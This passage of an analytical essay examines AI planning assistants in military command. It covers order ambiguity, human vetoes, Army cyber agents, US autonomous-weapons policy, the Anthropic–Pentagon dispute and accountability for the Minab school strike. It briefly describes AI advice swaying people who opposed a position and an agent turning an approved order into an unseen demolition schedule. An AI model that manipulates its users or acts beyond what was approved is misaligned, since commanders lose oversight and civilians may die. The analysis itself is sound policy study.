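Advice can also weaken a commander's objections. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Those conversations were about politics, but a commander who argues with a planning assistant about the option it recommends is in a similar situation.

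### Approving a sentence

Even a well-informed approval can go wrong if the software interprets the order differently from the commander. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone argues that ordinary language is too ambiguous for commanding machines. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. In ordinary language, the same words can mean different things, and speakers save effort by leaving listeners to fill the gaps from context and what they already know.

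Armies have long tried to make orders less ambiguous with fixed formats, standard vocabulary and the rule that radio operators repeat messages back. Freestone points out that orders still depend on shared training and unstated intentions, such as the wish to avoid casualties, and that vague orders led to disaster in the charge of the Light Brigade and at Gettysburg.

Suppose the commander approves a plan to "stop them at the bridge, but keep it usable if possible". An engineer from the same brigade would probably prepare the charges and wait for a further order. An LLM agent has to turn the sentence into a unit, a task, a place and a time that other software can use. It might leave out the charges to keep the bridge usable, or schedule the demolition because the enemy column is still moving. The commander, who approved only the original sentence, would not have seen either version.

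Freestone would let language models summarise, translate and search, but would keep agents away from command systems and never let them issue orders. When a model helps with planning, Freestone recommends structured requests and back-briefing, in which the system restates what it is about to do before anyone approves it. A person would then have to sign off any action outside the system. Back-briefing takes time and does not guarantee that the agent will do what it described.

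Freestone rightly expects ordinary language to remain ambiguous even as models improve. But people command each other in the same language, and it works because listeners use context and ask questions. A model with the division's order and the engineers' file also has context, and it can ask whether to prepare the charges. Freestone replies that human trust rests partly on punishment and shame, which do not restrain a machine. This is a strong reason not to treat an agent as a junior officer, but an agent could still draft orders. A practical compromise is for the commander to approve the structured version of each order, with its exact unit, place and time, because the other software will carry out that version.

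### When the machine is right

People who have been awake for two days also overlook fords and misread load limits. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as the human crews'. Software can also link each sentence of a plan to the report behind it, which an exhausted officer working from memory cannot do. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's research, following the AI can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

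Overruling a machine can also kill people, so requiring a human to decide does not always protect them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Whether a human veto helps depends on how well the commander can tell bad plans from good ones. Suppose 95 of 100 plans are good, and the commander rejects half of the five bad ones but also 3% of the good ones. The commander then stops an average of 2.5 bad plans and 2.85 good ones. If rejecting a good plan does as much harm as approving a bad one, the brigade would do slightly better without the veto. As the software improves, the commander has to distinguish good plans from bad ones more accurately for the veto to be worthwhile.

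The two mistakes are rarely equally serious, however. Rejecting a good plan may waste ten minutes or mean using the second-best option, while blowing up a bridge with civilians on it cannot be undone. The case for a human check is therefore strongest for actions that are irreversible or could kill people. For tasks such as sorting reports or formatting orders, a check may not be worth the time it takes.

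### How Army Cyber Command decides

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks and attacks enemy networks, decides for each task whether a human needs to check the work. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that in April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of eight to ten people, to build AI agents for jobs such as data engineer and analyst. By August, 17 groups of agents were scanning the military network every day.

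The agents are trained much like new employees. They first practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that each agent needs the same kind of job qualification as a person before it gets a mission, and that commanders decide what to delegate. People check the agents' work, correct their mistakes and retrain them. For each task, the task force asks whether the agent can do it alone or a person still needs to check the result, according to MeriTalk (2026). Ceder reports that a governance board makes that decision.

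Eubank said in October that all the work still had a human in the loop, but it is hard to tell how close the supervision is. The agents check in with the human team daily. If an agent can do six months of an officer's work in two days, it could do three months' worth between check-ins. Unless someone approves each result before it takes effect, this is closer to a human on the loop. Eubank described a clearer limit in August, saying that no agent had permission to accept operational risk on its own, but the command has not published the board's criteria or the agents' error rates.

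The Army is already preparing to give agents more autonomy. Under Project Griffin, agents would respond to intruders on its networks within limits that a human operator has set. Eubank told the October conference that the open question was whether people were ready to let an agent act.

This gradual approach suits network defence because many tasks repeat thousands of times and people can often find out quickly whether the agent was right. A headquarters could use it to remove duplicate reports or calculate fuel. It works poorly for choosing between three plans for a bridge, because a brigade makes few such decisions and never learns how the rejected plans would have turned out.

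### Making the check more useful

Source links let the commander open the engineers' file from the sentence that gives the load limit. They work best if the system marks the few facts the plan depends on, because following 37 links at 20 seconds each would take over 12 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are another reason to keep the text short. Links do not help with omissions such as the ford, because there is no sentence about it to click on. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

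A statement of uncertainty can direct the commander's attention to the weakest part of a plan. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets would presumably have trusted a misleading label too. An estimate of "80% likely" is useful only if plans given that estimate have worked about 80% of the time in tests. For the bridge, a statement that nobody has measured the water at the ford since March would be more helpful than a percentage.

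A second, independent plan gives the commander something to compare with the system's advice and a fallback if that advice is bad. One officer could spend five minutes sketching a plan on a paper map before anyone reads the system's answer. The sketch will be rough, but if it includes a ford that the system's three plans leave out, somebody will ask why. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes having several AI agents audit the advice. This is faster, but agents that read the same reports may miss the same things.

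Instructors can test how well a staff checks plans by putting faults into some of them during an exercise and counting how many the staff finds. If it finds 14 out of 20, its true detection rate is probably between 46% and 88%, so one exercise gives only a rough estimate. Some plans must be sound, or the staff will learn to reject everything. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports this method. People overruled the faulty chatbot more often when they received a reward for accuracy and immediate feedback on each answer, although wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. Instructors should keep planted errors out of real operations, where somebody might act on one.

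Drills without the system keep the staff able to plan without help. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who used AI during endoscopies and became worse at finding problems without it. Planning a battle is a different skill, but an officer who has not calculated a road march by hand for a year may no longer notice that 25 minutes is too short for one. The drills also prepare the brigade for times when jamming cuts off the model. However, they take time from other training, and a staff that is slow without the system will be tempted to skip them.

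## Who sets the limits and who answers for the result

The commander who approves the demolition at 05:52 works within limits that other people have set. The law of armed conflict binds everyone who fights, and no commander can waive it. A defence ministry sets military policy through orders to its own people, and it can rewrite them. The supplier's contract terms restrict what the customer may do with the model.

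A plan can respect some of these limits and break others. Suppose policy lets a brigade commander destroy bridges, and the supplier forbids only weapons that fire without a person. Destroying a bridge on the commander's order would break neither rule, but it would still be unlawful if the commander expected it to kill a busload of civilians for a small military gain. The consequences of breaking each limit also differ. A court can try an officer for a war crime, and the army can punish one who ignores policy, but a supplier can usually do little more than sue or stop deliveries.

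### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must build these weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive does not fix that level or require a person to approve every shot. According to Carahsoft's *DoD Directive 3000.09*, the weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions, and whoever authorises or operates it must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Senior officials also review autonomous weapons, except for some defensive ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) mentions systems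 that protect a base from a sudden mass attack while an operator supervises.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its exclusions include mines, unarmed drones and systems for cyber operations, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The directive does not bind the CIA, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic.

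A planning assistant that only drafts text is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover the system at the bridge. It is less clear whether the directive covers the platform around it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find and rank possible targets for the operator. A platform that nominates targets and passes firing data to the guns could arguably be part of such a weapon. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

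As a result, the directive requires an army to run realistic tests on a gun that picks its own targets, but not on an assistant whose advice a hurried commander nearly always accepts.

American policy changed twice in the first half of 2026. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document describes present practice as "human in the loop" and envisages moving to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The document also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but this describes current practice and does not address the future systems discussed in the disputed chapter.

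In a memorandum on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and to adopt AI in ways that respect the chain of command. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the memorandum's four aims as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that AI systems should be reliable and controllable, which could apply to a planning assistant as much as to a weapon. But it is a general aim, which is much weaker than a duty to test.

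### What the law requires of someone who takes advice

The law of armed conflict has no separate rule for advice from a machine. The most relevant rule is the rule of precaution. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats this duty as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined a treaty.

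What is feasible depends on the available time, information and equipment. The commander at the bridge has no time to study ten years of satellite images, but planners who choose a fixed building weeks before a war have that time. If they doubt whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not.

Under American practice, a commander may attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, because a commander can act only on what is known at the time. It is hard to determine when a belief based on a machine's output is reasonable.

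Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the international lawyer Natali Gbele, argues that the duty to verify must cover the software as well as the target. A commander who relies on intelligence officers still must judge how reliable their information is, and Gbele applies the same reasoning to a system that filters and ranks reports. A person's approval of the result does not satisfy the duty if opaque or poorly tested software shaped what that person saw.

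This is one lawyer's interpretation, not settled law, but it follows closely from the existing rule. It is hard to apply in practice because no brigade commander can evaluate a language model between 05:40 and 06:10, so the army that installs the system has to test it beforehand and tell commanders plainly what it gets wrong. A commander warned that the assistant often misses civilian buildings can hardly claim later that it was reasonable to trust it.

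The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, argued in its 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* that such systems should help human decision-makers, not replace them. In its revised doctrine, by contrast, the Pentagon suggests that the speed of future wars and the enemy's own AI may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems. This concern is serious because a slow decision can get soldiers killed, but an enemy's speed does not change what the law allows.

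International texts add few binding rules. The voluntary *Blueprint for Action*, which dozens of governments endorsed at the 2024 REAIM summit on military AI in Seoul, says that responsibility can never pass to a machine. At a United Nations Security Council debate on 24 November 2026, Iran called for UN oversight of military AI. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), an Iranian account, notes that major military powers have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Even if they agreed to one, it might not cover a system that only advises.

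### Anthropic's two restrictions

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* gives Anthropic's reasons. The company considers today's models too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone and worries about how AI surveillance would affect civil life. The Pentagon answered that private companies should not dictate how the armed forces operate. Both positions have some merit. A government answers to voters and courts, whereas a company could tighten its terms during a war. But a lawful use can still be unwise, and the developer may know the model's faults better than the buyer does.

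On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* explains that the law behind this label addresses sabotage by hostile foreign actors. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

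Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March in a preliminary ruling. On 27 August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that the government had punished the company for public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after installing them. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems.

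The ruling did not settle who should decide how the military uses a model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and nobody has to keep using Claude. Anthropic won the case but did not regain the Pentagon's classified work, which was already moving to other suppliers. A narrower case was still before the federal appeals court in Washington on 28 August, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

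For a command post, what the two restrictions did not cover matters most. They would not stop an officer from asking Claude for three plans to hold a bridge, and they did not keep Claude out of target selection. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, as part of the Maven platform, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The military kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran after the President's order, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

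Contract terms are also hard to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic's lack of hidden access helped it in court, but presumably prevents it from seeing whether its customer obeys the terms.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds a voluntary limit on suppliers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors might find that a company tested its model poorly, but the commitments do not cover how an army should check the model's advice.

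### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's order against Anthropic. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though planners had prepared many of them beforehand. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

During that first morning, one to three missiles, depending on the account, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, and nobody has published a final count, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes.

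The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two years before the war. By 2018 the building had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The evidence for the main claims varies in strength:

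| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a working school | Satellite images and its own website | Established |
| American forces hit it | Video, missile fragments, a preliminary military review and UN investigators | Very strong, though the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The American target database still listed it as a military site | Unnamed officials in several news reports | Consistent, but the Pentagon has not published the records |
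| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | A Bloomberg report | Plausible, but the analyst's note is not public |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the investigation | Reported, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| A language model chose the school | No report that establishes it | Unproven |

Outdated information has led to such disasters before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an old map. Faster planning leaves less time to find outdated records. Even if 99.9% of target records were correct, 13 of 13,000 strikes would hit the wrong kind of place.

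Some reports describe ignored warnings. The clearest example is the analyst's note from 2019, but the analyst had entered it in a system that was not connected to the main target database, so the people who approved the strike may never have seen it. An important question for the investigation is therefore whether anyone who could have corrected the database read the note.

### Maven, Palantir and Claude

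The officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The school's site still had its old military label in the system, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory information, but the officials did not know why.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault in Minab. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to expect more of such software than the contract specifies.

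After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some. Its addition shows that an automatic check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the researcher Marta Bo, states that such platforms already have functions to flag the age of data. If Maven had such a function and staff had switched it off, most of the blame would shift from the supplier to whoever configured the system.

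Claude's part is even less clear. Bo, relying on press reports from March, thought Claude was probably not the main cause, and former officials at the time blamed people and stale data. The officials who spoke in September cited over-reliance on AI, but they meant Maven, which combines many tools. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. The March and September accounts could both be true if some people left a wrong label in the database and others trusted the software to catch it, which would be automation bias.

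Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in Minab. That is believable for a supplier without access to the classified system, but it also means Anthropic cannot say whether Claude contributed to the deaths.

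### Waiting for the findings

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July. In September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November.

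In their own report, published on 17 September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes their view that American forces knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

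The investigators wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. In the Los Angeles Times, the officials instead stressed an old label for the whole compound. Both could have played a part, but they point to different failures. Checking a commander's location takes fresh intelligence, while anyone with recent images could have corrected the label.

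Lawyers disagree more about whether the attack was a war crime than about whether it broke international humanitarian law. Just Security argues that attacking a building that was in fact a school violates the rule of distinction on its face, and that failing to verify the target is a separate violation. But it considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely if nobody in the chain knew about the school, because the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge. Bo replies that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness, and finds it hard to believe that the planners did not at least accept the risk. The answer depends on what particular people knew that morning, which only the unpublished records can show.

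### Commander, staff, supplier and state

The commander answers for the decision to attack. Just Security explains that a commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes after knowing about them or consciously disregarding clear information. No public evidence shows that anyone told the commanders about the school. If more than one missile hit it, investigators also need to know whether anyone could have stopped the later ones after the first struck. At the bridge, a commander who had heard about a bus and approved the demolition anyway would be in a far worse position than one whose staff had not mentioned it.

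The staff is responsible for what reaches the commander. Targeting officers and military lawyers share the duty to verify, but a lawyer who relies on the same wrong label as the officers will approve the wrong target too. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which does not require intent to hit a school. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty to update or check the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it, at least through negligence. This applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a contractor's engineer.

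The supplier answers mainly for what it promised and what it knew. If Palantir's instructors had wrongly told officers that Maven would warn them about old data, the company would bear part of the blame even if the contract made the government responsible for the data. If Palantir had offered such a warning and the Pentagon had declined it, the blame would shift back to the Pentagon. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

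The state answers for its armed forces as a whole, even if no individual committed a crime. It also decides how much checking is possible. Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school. If each review took half an hour, ten people would need a little over six working days to check 1,000 targets, while one person would need more than 62. Better software could shorten this, but the planners had also chosen not to involve the team. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

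Iran also has duties. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a retired British air force lawyer, writes that having a school so close to a military compound apparently breached Iran's duty to protect civilians. Such a breach would not release an attacker from the duty to verify the target.

Boothby lists questions that an inquiry should answer, including which information planners considered, which they left out and why. Each possible finding needs its own records:

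| Possible finding | Records that could support or refute it |
|---|---|
| The commander knew of a doubt and went ahead | The target file as the commander saw it, messages about the site, the approval and its time |
| The commander or crew could have stopped later missiles | Launch times, video of the first impact, and orders given after it |
| The staff failed to verify the site | Dates of the database entries and images, the 2019 note and who could read it, the legal review and the estimate of civilian harm |
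| The software hid or spread the mistake | Maven's version and settings, its inputs, any warnings it displayed, and the ranking it produced |
| A language model contributed | The complete prompt, the model's answer, and any edits before a person approved it |
| The supplier misled its users | The contract, manuals, training material, fault reports and requests for new features |
| The government made proper checks impossible | Orders on the number and timing of strikes, staffing decisions and warnings about their effects |
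| Iran failed to protect the school | Records of why it stood there and who approved the site |

A complete audit log in the command post would supply most of the records about the commander, the staff and the software, but not the supplier's sales promises or the minister's decision to cut the staff who check for civilians. Investigators would have to get those from the supplier and the ministry, which both have reason to want the blame to stay with the officer who clicked "approve".
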